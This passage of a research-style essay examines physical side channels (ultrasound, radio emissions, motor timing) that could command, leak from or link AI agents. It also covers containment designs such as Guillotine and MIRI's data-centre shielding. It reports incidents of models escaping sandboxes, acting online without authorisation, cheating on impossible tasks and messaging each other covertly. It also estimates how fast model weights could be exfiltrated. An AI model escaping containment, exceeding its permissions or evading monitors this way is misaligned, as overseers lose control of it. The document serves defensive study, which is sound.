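| Anthropic | July to September | Misconfigured connection | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents |
| Meta | August | Misconfigured connection | One company |
| Google | September | Same issue, according to Irregular | Three companies |

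The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. Because nobody had tried to keep the model offline, the incident concerned whether it would respect limits on its behaviour.

### When the easy exits are closed

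None of these incidents involved sound, radio or any other physical channel, but this is very weak evidence about whether a model would use one. The models were looking for a target they could reach over a network, and in most cases a network connection was available. A hidden sound would not have helped them complete the task, even if there had been a microphone next to the server.

OpenAI's incident is more informative because its models started in an isolated environment. They got out through a software flaw, the kind of weakness that worried Babcock and colleagues more than improvised radios did. But a software flaw is an easier exit than a physical channel, especially for models that developers are testing on their ability to find such flaws. The case shows that some models will look for another way out when the obvious one is closed, but not what they would try after that.

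Anthropic has since tested whether its models will deliberately cross boundaries, including with tasks that a model cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a simulated version of its original incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The published summary does not describe any test of a physical exit.

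Anthropic's large transcript search has a blind spot much like ESET's. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. A transcript of a program that used a speaker or the processor's radio emissions could have lacked those signs. The search is good evidence that similar internet incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, but it wasn't designed to find physical channels.

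## Two designs for limiting physical leakage

Operators can limit physical leakage where an AI's requests reach the hardware and in the space around the machine. There is a design for each, but neither has been built yet. Guillotine, from computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, would put a checkpoint between a model and every device it can use. A study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes enclosures, jamming and sensors around the racks in a data centre.

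### Guillotine

A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes one for AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity. The design assumes that the model is malicious and studies its sandbox for a way out. The model can receive inputs and send outputs only through "ports", each connected to one device, such as a network card, a graphics processor (GPU) or an industrial actuator. The hypervisor grants the ports and monitors everything that passes through them.

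On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the programs it supervises use the same processor cores and leave traces in shared parts such as caches, which a hostile program can sometimes read. Guillotine removes this sharing by running the model and the hypervisor on separate groups of cores, each with its own memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their contents, or switch them off. The model's cores have no wiring that would let them do the same to the hypervisor's. The hypervisor also stops the model from creating new executable code, so the model cannot rewrite itself.

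Guillotine does not let the model operate devices directly, although servers often allow virtual machines to do so because it is faster. To use a speaker, the model would write a request in memory shared by both groups of cores, then alert a hypervisor core. That core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the speaker. The hardware limits how often the model can send alerts, so it cannot disable the hypervisor by flooding it with them.

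A separate detector decides whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues suggest several ways to build one but otherwise treat it as a black box, so the design depends heavily on a part that they leave open. If the detector raises an alarm, the system can move to a stricter isolation level:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal restrictions |
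| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores keep their power so that the hypervisor can examine them |
| Offline | Kill switches power down every core and disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | Kill switches damage the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

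Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Three of them can impose a stricter level, but five must agree to relax one, in case the model has manipulated some of them. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't loosen it. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

For physical channels, the important step is from "severed" to "offline". A severed model cannot use a speaker, but any core that is still working emits radio waves until the power is cut.

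### What a port monitor sees of a speaker or motor

The port to a speaker carries the audio samples before they become sound. A monitor there receives a cleaner signal than any microphone in the room. It could transcribe the words, and detect and block data tones or near-ultrasound. A monitor at a motor's port could record every command and the exact length of the pauses between commands.

It has no information about what happens next, such as whether an Echo picks up the words. It also could not detect the hum of a motor unless the machine had a suitable sensor.

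Messages hidden in permitted output are a harder problem. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* that Guillotine's mechanisms could work against malicious AI, but a reader, Clive Robinson, replied that any channel with redundancy can carry a covert message. A channel has redundancy if the same content could take more than one form. Speech has plenty of redundancy in word choice and pauses, and a monitor can log both without recognising a code in them.

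A port monitor is more useful against inaudible commands. In DolphinAttack, the microphone's circuit turned the ultrasound back into speech, so a monitor could transcribe the command from the microphone's samples even if nobody in the room heard it. Identifying who gave the command would require another method.

Some channels use no port. A program can shape a computer's radio emissions just by reading and writing memory, as BitJabber did, and Guillotine lets the model manage its own memory. The side-channel protections that Mickens and colleagues propose cover traces inside the processor, not radio or sound. Their ban on new executable code would help, because the model could not load a program written to shape emissions. But if the operator had installed an interpreter, a program that follows instructions stored as ordinary data, the ban would not stop the model from running such a program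 through it.

Sound also bypasses one of Guillotine's network rules. To prevent dangerous models from improving one another, each hypervisor identifies itself when it connects to another computer and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems. Two agents talking through speakers, as in the GibberLink demonstration, do not exchange this identification.

### Objections to Guillotine

The most detailed published criticism of the paper is Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*. Edera has a commercial interest because it sells hypervisors, but it also praises the paper's idea that AI models could run on much simpler hypervisors.

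The first objection to this design is that it may be too slow, because every exchange between the model and a device has to pass through the hypervisor's cores. The paper does not estimate the delay. Delay is a serious problem for GPUs, which do most of a model's calculations and move enormous amounts of data, but it matters much less for transducers. A voice model's usual audio stream is 384,000 bits per second, and balancing the simulated four-legged robot in Anthropic's tests took about 83 commands a second. An operator could therefore route the speaker and motors through a hypervisor even if doing the same for the GPUs proved too slow.

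Edera also points out that a detector tailored to one model may not work on the next, and that an isolated model could still influence people through convincing emails or documents. The second point applies equally to speech, since no checkpoint can make a permitted conversation harmless. An agent that manages other companies' systems also needs many permissions to do its job.

Edera compares the cable cutting and burning to science fiction. Mickens and colleagues concede that their discussion is speculative, since the models it concerns did not yet exist. But the two most drastic levels are the easiest part of the design to drop, and the checkpoint does not depend on them.

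Two later systems, which enforce permissions outside the agent as Guillotine would, make the checkpoint look more practical. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a working system that runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment. It uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of its behaviour, which Mickens and colleagues had cited as a model for their hypervisor. On AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. *Airlock* (2026) puts the rules and the audit log in a separate virtual machine with hardware protection, to preserve them even if an agent takes over the operating system.

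### MIRI's leakage budget for data centres

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses a different adversary, the owner of the building. In its scenario, inspectors would check compliance with an international agreement on how countries may use AI chips. They would use network taps, devices that intercept the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a tap but assumes that someone else will prevent secret communication devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also makes limits on side channels a condition for relying on taps. The MIRI study, also by Naci Cankaya, examines whether inspectors could enforce such limits at a reasonable cost.

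The owner may be a government that hides transmitters inside its servers, so the study considers channels much faster than those malware or an AI agent could create with ordinary parts. Purpose-built ultrasonic equipment has sent 180,000 bits per second across 6 m of air, about 3,600 times SmartAttack's highest rate. Other experiments sent 17 million bits per second through a 63.5 mm steel block. Hidden modems could send millions of bits per second along power cables.

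The study's design allows a few kilobits per second of leakage rather than trying to stop it all. The owner would want to train or run AI models in secret, which usually means moving a lot of data, and copying even a mid-sized model at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. The allowance makes the defences far cheaper and lets the inspectors ignore inherently slow channels, such as ODINI's magnetic one.

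The study also simplifies by assuming that the owner wants to avoid getting caught. Unlike a thief, who needs to steal a secret only once, a government that secretly breaks an agreement loses if inspectors catch it once. Each extra layer of detection therefore makes cheating less attractive, even if no single layer is reliable.

#### Inspection, attenuation, jamming and listening

Inspectors first look for hardware that has no legitimate purpose in a server, such as ultrasonic transducers or hidden optical fibre. They can open servers, X-ray parts or take a random sample apart. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden hardware and inspectors examine n racks, the chance of finding at least one is

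1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspecting ten randomly chosen racks has about a 65% chance of finding an altered one if one rack in ten is altered, but less than a 10% chance if it is one in a hundred. These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered rack. MIRI is unsure whether even a destructive examination would find the best-hidden devices.

The second layer weakens any signal that remains. In the study's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds a group of eight racks, with more metal between them. Air, cables and cooling water pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, because the openings leak far more than the metal does. Vibration-absorbing mounts and gaps between the racks block sound in solid materials. The cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals in the water. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack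 would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

Jamming then adds noise that the sender cannot predict. Directional transmitters aim radio noise at the racks, and the enclosure keeps most of it from escaping.

The inspectors also listen for signals that should not be there. To keep their own noise from hiding these signals, they can turn the jammer off for a moment without warning, or give the sensor an exact copy of the noise to subtract. Ordinary radios have already reduced known noise by 39 decibels, or about 8,000 times in power, by subtracting it. Turning the jammer off works especially well against hidden sound. Sound travels so slowly that by the time the sender notices the jammer has stopped, its signal is already on the way to the sensor.

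#### Why the example needs 62 decibels

The study combines the layers in the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP / J)

C is the channel capacity and B is the bandwidth. P is the power of the strongest signal a sender could emit without inspectors or sensors detecting it, a is the fraction of that power that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the jamming noise. Inspection and listening reduce P, shielding reduces a, and jamming increases J.

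Suppose the sender can use a band 1 gigahertz wide, or a billion hertz, and the inspectors want to limit it to 1 kilobit per second. The capacity must then be a millionth of the bandwidth. Solving the formula gives

aP / J = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The noise must therefore have about 1.4 million times the power of the signal. Every ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, so the signal has to be about 62 decibels below the noise.

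The figure is the final difference between signal and noise, which depends on the jamming as well as the enclosure. If a hidden transmitter were 30 decibels stronger than the jamming, the shielding would have to weaken its signal by 92 decibels. In tests, some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification have achieved reductions of 100 decibels at many radio frequencies. Racks of AI chips are harder to enclose because they need so much air, power and fibre, so the study's design relies on several cheaper layers.

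When the signal is this weak, capacity is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so each tenfold cut in leakage requires lowering that ratio by another 10 decibels. Reducing the limit from 1 kilobit to 1 bit per second would require a signal about 92 decibels below the noise. No finite reduction brings the leakage to zero, so a defender who insists on zero would have to keep spending indefinitely.

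The limit also has to cover all the channels together. Commercial power filters let low frequencies through, and the 64 power cables of one eight-rack unit could still leak a total of 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second, according to the study. Jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. Even then, 64 cables at 50 bits per second each would leak 3.2 kilobits per second, most of the allowance.

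#### Cost and untested parts

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each unit of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's value. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make suitable power filters to order and largely by hand, so the cost of mass-producing them is uncertain.

The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost much more. Taking apart ten racks would destroy up to $40 million of equipment, enough to pay for the defences on more than 250 units at the higher price. Inspectors could save money by examining only the cheaper parts, but they would then have to guess where the owner had hidden something.

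The conclusions come from a three-week research sprint, and there is no prototype. The study claims that its list of physical channels is comprehensive but asks readers to find gaps. It recommends that governments build and attack a prototype before trusting the design. In a working paper published the following month, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya still lists the main parts of the work as open problems: affordable power filters, enclosures suitable for mass production, and a demonstration of jamming and listening together. The formula is well established, but nobody has shown that real equipment can keep the signal and noise at the required levels.

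### When the adversary is the model

The capacity limit applies to any sender, so shielding and jamming would work as well against an AI model as against a government. In some ways a model is easier to defend against, because the building's owner is now on the defender's side and the model cannot install an ultrasonic transmitter without persuading someone to help. Mickens and colleagues would address that risk by regularly checking for new hardware.

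If time were short, MIRI would start with radio emissions from standard components and signals in power cables, because these channels can be fast without hidden hardware. They are also the data-centre channels that a model running its own code would be most likely to reach. Inspection would help little, because the transmitter is the server's ordinary memory or processor.

The allowance of a few kilobits per second is much harder to defend in this case. It would prevent a model from copying itself quickly, but not from leaking an encryption key in under a second. Cankaya makes a similar distinction in the working paper, where the small computers that would audit an owner's confidential data need stricter protection than the main data centre because leaking even a few bits could matter. These computers might fill only three racks, which makes that protection affordable. A laboratory testing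 a dangerous model is more like this small auditing facility than a whole data centre, especially if the model has access to secrets.

Deterrence may not carry over either. A government that breaks an agreement has to live with the consequences of exposure, but a model might accept getting caught if a single short message achieved its goal. Whether the threat of shutdown would deter it depends on its goals, which the operator is trying to find out. Detection is therefore useful against a model mainly if it leads to a quick response, which Guillotine's isolation levels provide.

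### Why neither design suits a home robot

A home robot has to move between rooms, so it can't stay in a metal box. Without an enclosure, jamming would also disrupt the household's phones and Wi-Fi. MIRI leaves the legality of jamming aside but suggests that the enclosure may help because it keeps the noise inside, which a house would not do.

Inspection and listening are also much less useful for a home robot. An ultrasonic transducer in a server is suspicious because servers don't need one, but a robot needs its speaker, microphones and motors. Sensors would have to pick out a hidden signal from the noise of televisions, conversations and kitchen appliances, and they would record the family in the process. The study assumes guards, cameras and controlled access, whereas visitors to a home bring their phones.

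Guillotine transfers better to robots because its checkpoint can be mounted on the robot. A separate processor could limit the audio sampling rate and record every motor command. The emergency levels are harder to apply. Cutting the power makes a server harmless, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding. Taking away the motor ports has the same effect if the model controls the joints directly. A robot therefore needs a simple controller outside the model that can bring it to a safe stop before the power is cut.

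## What an agent would need in order to use these channels

Guillotine and MIRI's data-centre design both assume an adversary that is ready to use a physical channel. A real agent would need a transducer, or some other part that gives off or picks up a signal, and enough access to control that part or read its data. At the same time, it would need another device that is listening or sending, some knowledge of its surroundings, enough time, and a reason to use the channel. In most published experiments the researchers arranged these conditions themselves, so the results show that the channels work but not that an agent in normal use could meet every condition.

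### Which parts an agent can control

Access depends mainly on how the operator has deployed the model. Three common arrangements differ a lot:

- A hosted voice agent runs on its provider's servers and exchanges a fixed audio stream with an app. It cannot run programs on the user's device.
- An agent with code execution on a device runs ordinary programs on a laptop or home computer, without administrator rights.
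- A robot controller is a language model that sends movement commands to the robot's own software and gets back camera images and status readings.

Sensors can receive data that someone sends on purpose. Guri's survey of air-gap channels includes phones whose motion sensors picked up vibrations from a nearby computer, and security cameras that exchanged data in infrared light. A computer's motors can also send data. In *DiskSpy*, Xu, Wen and colleagues sent data out of an isolated computer through the vibrations of its hard disk, and read those vibrations from a distance with millimetre-wave radio.

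The last three columns of the table cover only the agent's side of the channel. None of the three agents comes with a receiver.

| Part | Published result | What it required | Hosted voice agent | Agent running code on a device | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An Echo obeyed spoken commands from its own speaker; laptops sent data in near-ultrasound | For speech, a voice-controlled device in earshot; for near-ultrasound, direct use of the sound card | Speech only | Both, if the sandbox allows use of the sound card | Speech, if the robot has a voice |
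| Microphone | Assistants and voice models acted on inaudible commands | A model that accepts what it hears | Yes | If it takes spoken instructions | If it takes spoken instructions |
| Motion or optical sensor | A gyroscope, a lidar and computer mice picked up speech from loudspeakers | Detailed raw readings and software to decode them | No | If ordinary programs can read the sensor | Usually not, because it gets processed data |
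| Motor | Observers identified a robot's movements by sound; computers sent data with fans and disks | For observers, a recording; for senders, control of the motor's activity | No | Disk probably, fan usually not | Order and timing of movements; finer control only if it can run programs |
| Processor and memory | Programs sent data by radio, sound and magnetic fields | Permission to run an ordinary program | No | Yes | Only if it can run programs on the robot |

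The hosted voice agent meets the requirement in only two rows, and in both it is talking and listening as designed. Giving an agent permission to run code changes more of the answers than adding any extra part.

### Finding a receiver

The speaker channel is unusual because an unmodified product, such as an Echo, can act as the receiver. Most other outbound channels need equipment or software that someone has prepared. Even *TEMPEST-LoRa*, which works with ordinary receivers, needs someone to collect and decode the message.

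An agent acting alone would find it hard to arrange a receiver. To use a stranger's phone, it would have to get software onto the phone, and if it can do that, it probably has a network connection and doesn't need to send data by sound. The main exception is a second agent on a neighbouring machine, which could run the receiving software itself.

The agent also has to know what is around it. Esposito and colleagues knew where their Echo stood and what it controlled, but whether a command usually worked or usually failed still depended on the Echo's position. A voice agent on a phone call doesn't normally know whether there is a smart speaker in the room at the other end, or whether the owner is standing next to it. It might find out through a camera or from ordinary conversation.

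### How long a key or a model takes to send

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the rate. An encryption key of 4,096 bits takes 102 seconds at 40 bits per second. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are far larger. MIRI gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, which makes 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits.

| Rate (bits per second) | Where the rate comes from | 4,096-bit key | 70-gigabyte model | Same model compressed to 10 gigabytes |
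|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ODINI's highest rate | Under 2 minutes | About 440 years | About 64 years |
| 5,000 | MIRI's example of tolerable leakage | 0.8 seconds | About 3.5 years | About 6 months |
| 300,000 | BitJabber at close range | 0.01 seconds | About 22 days | About 3 days |
| 8.1 million | TrojPix at its peak | Under 0.001 seconds | About 19 hours | Under 3 hours |

The last column uses a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models so that they still run quickly, but a thief can accept a version that takes a lot of computation to repair. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on about a billion tokens (word fragments), its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. A 70-billion-parameter model that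 compressed as well would take up about 10 gigabytes.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may shrink much further, to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would reduce the time at 5,000 bits per second to about 16 days. But this figure is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on whether a model of that size still worked after compression.

The bottom row also needs careful reading. Researchers at Shandong University measured the peak rate of TrojPix, their video-cable method, separately from its maximum range of 208 m (The Hacker News, *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*, 2026). The method also requires a screen on a digital cable, which many servers and robots lack. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stops transmitting whenever someone uses the computer. With eight unused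 hours a night, 19 hours of transmission would take three nights.

TrojPix is also unusually fast. The same paper lists the rates of 15 earlier physical channels, and only two exceed 5,000 bits per second. At the median rate of 480 bits per second, sending the key would take under nine seconds and sending the uncompressed model would take 37 years. These are published best rates, so both would probably take longer under ordinary conditions.

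#### The risk of a long transfer

A long transfer also gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model of theft over a network:

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

Here p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any one day, and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1%, a transfer of 22 days succeeds about 80% of the time, one of six months about 15% of the time, and one of three and a half years about twice in a million attempts. The risk of detection barely affects the theft of a key that takes two minutes to transfer. The formula assumes that every day carries the same risk and that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

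#### What fits through a slow channel

Like keys and passwords, algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train, are small secrets. RAND, a US research organisation, contrasts these insights with model weights. Insights can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations or visible screens. A page of 500 words is about 24,000 bits, which would take ten minutes to send at 40 bits per second.

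A stolen secret still has to be useful to whoever receives it. A leaked key to a model's encrypted weights, for example, doesn't give anyone the model unless they also have the encrypted file.

Coordination needs even less data. Two agents that have already agreed on a plan could use a single bit to mean "start". Detailed cooperation requires more, but a 100-character message takes only 20 seconds to send at 40 bits per second. A channel can therefore be fast enough to leak secrets or coordinate agents but far too slow to leak a model's weights.

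### Three threats that need different evidence

Discussions of physical channels often treat three threats as one: an outsider who commands the agent, an outsider who uses the agent's device to leak data, and an agent that acts on its own initiative.

#### An outsider commands the agent

The threat of an outsider sending commands to an agent through these channels has the most direct evidence. DolphinAttack, NUIT and Sirens' Whisper all used commercial devices or models, as did the experiments in which an Echo obeyed commands played through its own speaker. The outsider supplies the transmitting equipment, the knowledge of the room and the motive. The agent only has to hear the command and obey it, so even a well-meaning agent can be vulnerable.

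The radio reception that Staat and colleagues found is also an inbound channel, but it does not belong here. Their boards passed on a message only because the researchers had already installed software to listen for it.

#### An outsider leaks data through the device

Most research on isolated computers concerns this threat. In experiments such as Guri's RAMBO, the malware is already on the computer and a receiver is nearby.

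These experiments don't involve an AI agent, and the same malware would work on a computer that had never run one. They show what the hardware can leak. Evidence about real attackers has to come from investigations such as ESET's, which found attackers using USB drives but not sound or radio. An AI agent adds to the threat mainly by giving outsiders another way in, if they can trick it into running their code.

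#### The agent acts on its own account

The evidence is weakest here, because the agent would have to be both able and inclined to use a channel without anyone outside directing it.

The closest test of ability comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026. The company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. In one group of tests, agents in separate virtual machines had to exchange data without a network connection or shared writable files. They did so through the hardware that the virtual machines shared, a kind of leak that Lampson described in 1973.

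Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents built the channel when asked, and warns that an outsider who hijacked an agent could use the same method to leak data. The tests show that the agents had the skill to build such a channel, but not that they would choose to use it. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), most of the tests specified the route or supplied the encoding, and most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. In one test, however, OpenAI supplied only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents built a channel and agreed on an encoding themselves.

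This goes beyond the evidence from people's experiments because AI agents both sent and received the message. But the agents shared one physical computer, so the message did not cross an air gap, and both were trying to get it through because OpenAI had given them that task.

Evidence that agents are inclined to use unsanctioned channels comes from incidents in which nobody asked them to. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the July tests that led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate tens of thousands of agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. The messaging began when agents, usually ones whose task was accidentally impossible, looked for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store.

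A slow physical channel could not have supported cooperation on that scale. Even if each message had been only 100 characters long, a single link at 40 bits per second would have needed 16 days to carry them all. Some of the items were files, which would probably have taken longer.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September. According to 机器之心, an internal research model was doing an ordinary search for information about a person. When the search stalled, the model used a gap in the network filtering to contact an outside chatbot, although nobody had told it to test the filter.

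There is therefore published evidence that agents can use channels in shared hardware when instructed to, and that they are inclined to use software channels without instruction. These findings make it easier than it was in 2025 to imagine an agent choosing sound, radio or movement by itself, but there is no published case of one doing so.

### Whether physical channels deserve attention yet

In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that even an air gap might not stop AI agents from communicating. He gave the example of one computer running hot while another detects the change in temperature.

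*OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right* (Dellinger, 2026) replied that this was a distraction. The research behind the warning was probably BitWhisper, a 2015 method from Ben-Gurion University that sent 1 to 8 bits an hour between malware-infected computers no more than 40 cm apart. Even at the highest rate, sending a 4,096-bit key would take three weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had not been monitoring the written reasoning of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Noam Brown said in the same interview that monitoring would have shut the attack down immediately.

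BitWhisper is also better evidence of the threat from malware than of that from agents acting on their own, because people wrote the software for both computers.

Other evidence also supports putting software first. All the known incidents with AI models used software or an open connection, and real air-gap attacks used USB drives. SC Media ranks preventing infection as the most important defence even against TrojPix. OpenAI's tests also suggest that some software escape routes remain open. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. An agent that can escape its virtual machine or reach the internet has little use for a radio channel.

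The argument for taking these channels seriously is that developers are now closing the easier routes out of containment. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, the company will no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training. The models will instead practise browsing in an offline copy of the web. Each route that OpenAI closes makes the remaining ones relatively more important, including shared hardware and eventually physical emissions.

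Models are also becoming more capable, and Dellinger accepts that they might improve on older techniques. Some of the channels available to them are much faster than heat. TrojPix's peak rate is more than three billion times that of BitWhisper, which uses heat, and TrojPix needs only an ordinary program on the sending computer. Keeping malware out would not stop an agent that the operator has installed.

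Dellinger's order of priorities is better for a data centre at present. The agents there have repeatedly found software flaws, while a physical channel would also need a receiver inside a guarded building. Shared hardware comes next, since OpenAI's agents have already used it. Sound and radio matter most in the few places where a model has access to valuable secrets and the operator has already dealt with the easier routes.

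The order is different for a voice assistant or a home robot. Its microphone is an open inbound channel from the day its owner switches it on, and an outsider can use it whether or not the software exits have been closed. Delaying a fix also does more harm in these products. A developer can patch a sandbox or replace a model in days, but a microphone that turns ultrasound into speech stays in use for as long as the owner keeps the device, and later software updates may connect it to more capable agents with more tools.

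## What sandboxing and monitoring should cover

Designers can remove the things an agent needs to use a physical channel, one at a time, starting with the hardware. Few published experiments have tested a defence on a working AI agent, so the case for most of these controls rests on how the channels work rather than on trials.

### Leave out parts the agent does not need

A robot without a microphone is much harder to command by sound. A robot vacuum that takes its instructions from a phone app needs neither a microphone nor a speaker. If the owner needs either one only occasionally, a physical switch can disconnect it the rest of the time. A software mute setting is weaker because malware, or an agent with enough access, could turn it off without the owner noticing.

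Designers should choose which parts to sandbox and monitor based on what each part can do, not what it is called. MOSQUITO turned speakers into microphones, and Mic-E-Mouse recovered speech from a computer mouse. Designers should also include unused radios, since attackers could reach both the Echo and Unitree's robots over Bluetooth.

A legged robot needs motion sensors to balance, and every robot needs a processor and memory. These parts can't be removed, so the designer has to limit what the agent can do with them.

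### A device broker in place of raw access

A device broker is a trusted program that sits between an agent and hardware and decides which of the agent's requests to carry out. Guillotine's ports would do this for extremely dangerous models, but a broker for an ordinary robot can be much simpler. The agent can ask the broker to speak a sentence or drive to the kitchen, but has no permission to open the sound card or set a motor's speed itself. The broker has to run outside the agent's sandbox, preferably on its own processor, because an agent that could rewrite the broker would control the hardware directly.

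#### Limits on sound

The sample rates of current voice services are convenient limits for outgoing sound. A broker can remove near-ultrasound, even if the agent's own program produced it, by converting all outgoing sound to 24,000 samples a second, which is OpenAI's default, or to the 16,000 that Gemini Live takes as input. The broker must filter out the high frequencies before it discards samples, or they will reappear as lower tones.

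Telephone formats, at 8,000 samples a second, limit frequencies more strictly but make consonants such as "s" and "f" harder to tell apart. They would still let through data tones like those in the GibberLink demonstration. A broker could block such tones by accepting only text and passing it to a speech synthesiser that the agent does not control. The robot would then lose much of the natural timing and expression of a model that generates speech directly.

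#### Limits on sensors

A broker can give the agent an obstacle map and withhold the lidar's raw measurements. It should also keep control of the lidar's rotation, since LidarPhone needed the laser to stay still.

The broker should limit how often the agent can read motion sensors. At ten readings a second, the agent can follow movements of up to 5 Hz, while the lowest frequencies of most adult voices are above 80 Hz. The broker should also average the sensor's output over each tenth of a second, so that faster vibrations largely cancel out. Without averaging, speech can still appear in the slower readings as lower frequencies, and *Gyrophone* recognised words partly from speech that appeared this way. The robot's balance controller still needs the fast readings, but it can get them without passing them to the agent.

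#### Limits on movement

For motors, the broker can limit speed and force and accept only approved actions. The timing of those actions can still carry a message. If an agent sends one command every ten seconds and an observer can distinguish eight delays, each command can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At that rate of 0.3 bits per second, sending a 256-bit key would take about 14 minutes. Releasing the commands at fixed intervals removes this channel. The broker should also plan the route itself, because an agent could send a bit by choosing between two equally good routes.

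A broker cannot control emissions from the processor and memory, because a program uses both without requesting access to a device. The operator can either block the agent from running code on the robot or run the code on a guarded server where visitors cannot bring a receiver. With a server, the robot depends on its internet connection.

### Commands that arrive as sound

A voice agent should treat everything it hears as untrusted input. Detectors such as EarArray can catch some inaudible commands, but they can't verify that an audible command came from someone authorized to give it. The broker therefore has to decide based on the action requested. It can switch on a light for anyone, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

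Making purchases, operating door locks, placing calls and sending messages should need confirmation by a method that sound cannot trigger, such as a button on the robot or a prompt on the owner's phone. A spoken "yes" or PIN is not enough, because it is also sound. The broker should write the prompt from the command it is about to carry out. If the agent wrote the prompt, it could show "turn on the hall light" when the owner was actually approving a command to unlock the door.

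People who see too many prompts would start approving them without reading, so only a few actions should require confirmation. An emergency stop should never require it. Someone could then halt the robot with a recording of the word "stop", but an interrupted chore is better than an arm that keeps moving while the owner looks for a phone to confirm.

### Recording what leaves the speaker

A software log records what the broker sent to the speaker, and a separate recorder on the speaker's wires captures what actually arrived. If the recording contains sound that is missing from the log, another program has probably reached the speaker. If the recording contains energy above the broker's limit, the filter has failed or something has bypassed it.

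The recorder needs a higher sampling rate than the voice stream. At 96,000 samples a second, it can capture frequencies up to 48 kHz, and with 16-bit samples it produces about 690 megabytes per hour. Recording on the wires avoids the false alarms that motion sensors and other household sources of ultrasound would cause with a room microphone, and it captures far less of the family's conversation.

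Monitoring should similarly compare the motor commands in the log with the current in the motor's wires. This would reveal small, rapid movements that nobody requested. Neither comparison would flag a hand tapping on a table at the agent's command, because the movement would match the command.

### Listing the devices nearby

The operator also needs a list of devices within earshot that shows whether each one can record, respond to voice commands or connect to the internet. These are the devices the agent can use as tools. If the robot has no permission to unlock the front door but a smart speaker in the hall can unlock it on a voice command, the owner should turn off voice unlocking on the speaker.

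A secure laboratory can keep such a list accurate by controlling what people bring in, but a household's list of its speakers, televisions and laptops becomes incomplete whenever a guest arrives with a phone. The household's list is therefore more useful for finding devices that accept commands, which mostly stay in one place, than for ruling out hidden receivers.

### What existing rules require

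Several of these controls have counterparts in SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, last updated July 2026) lists Release 5.2.0, from August 2025, as the latest version. Its changes do not affect the controls below.

| Control | Requirement | Limitation for voice and robot agents |
|---|---|---|
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | Identify possible channels and estimate their bandwidth | Optional for most systems |
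| SC-42, sensor capability and data | Restrict devices that can sense their surroundings in designated areas, and tell people when sensors are active | Concerns sensing, not speech or movement |
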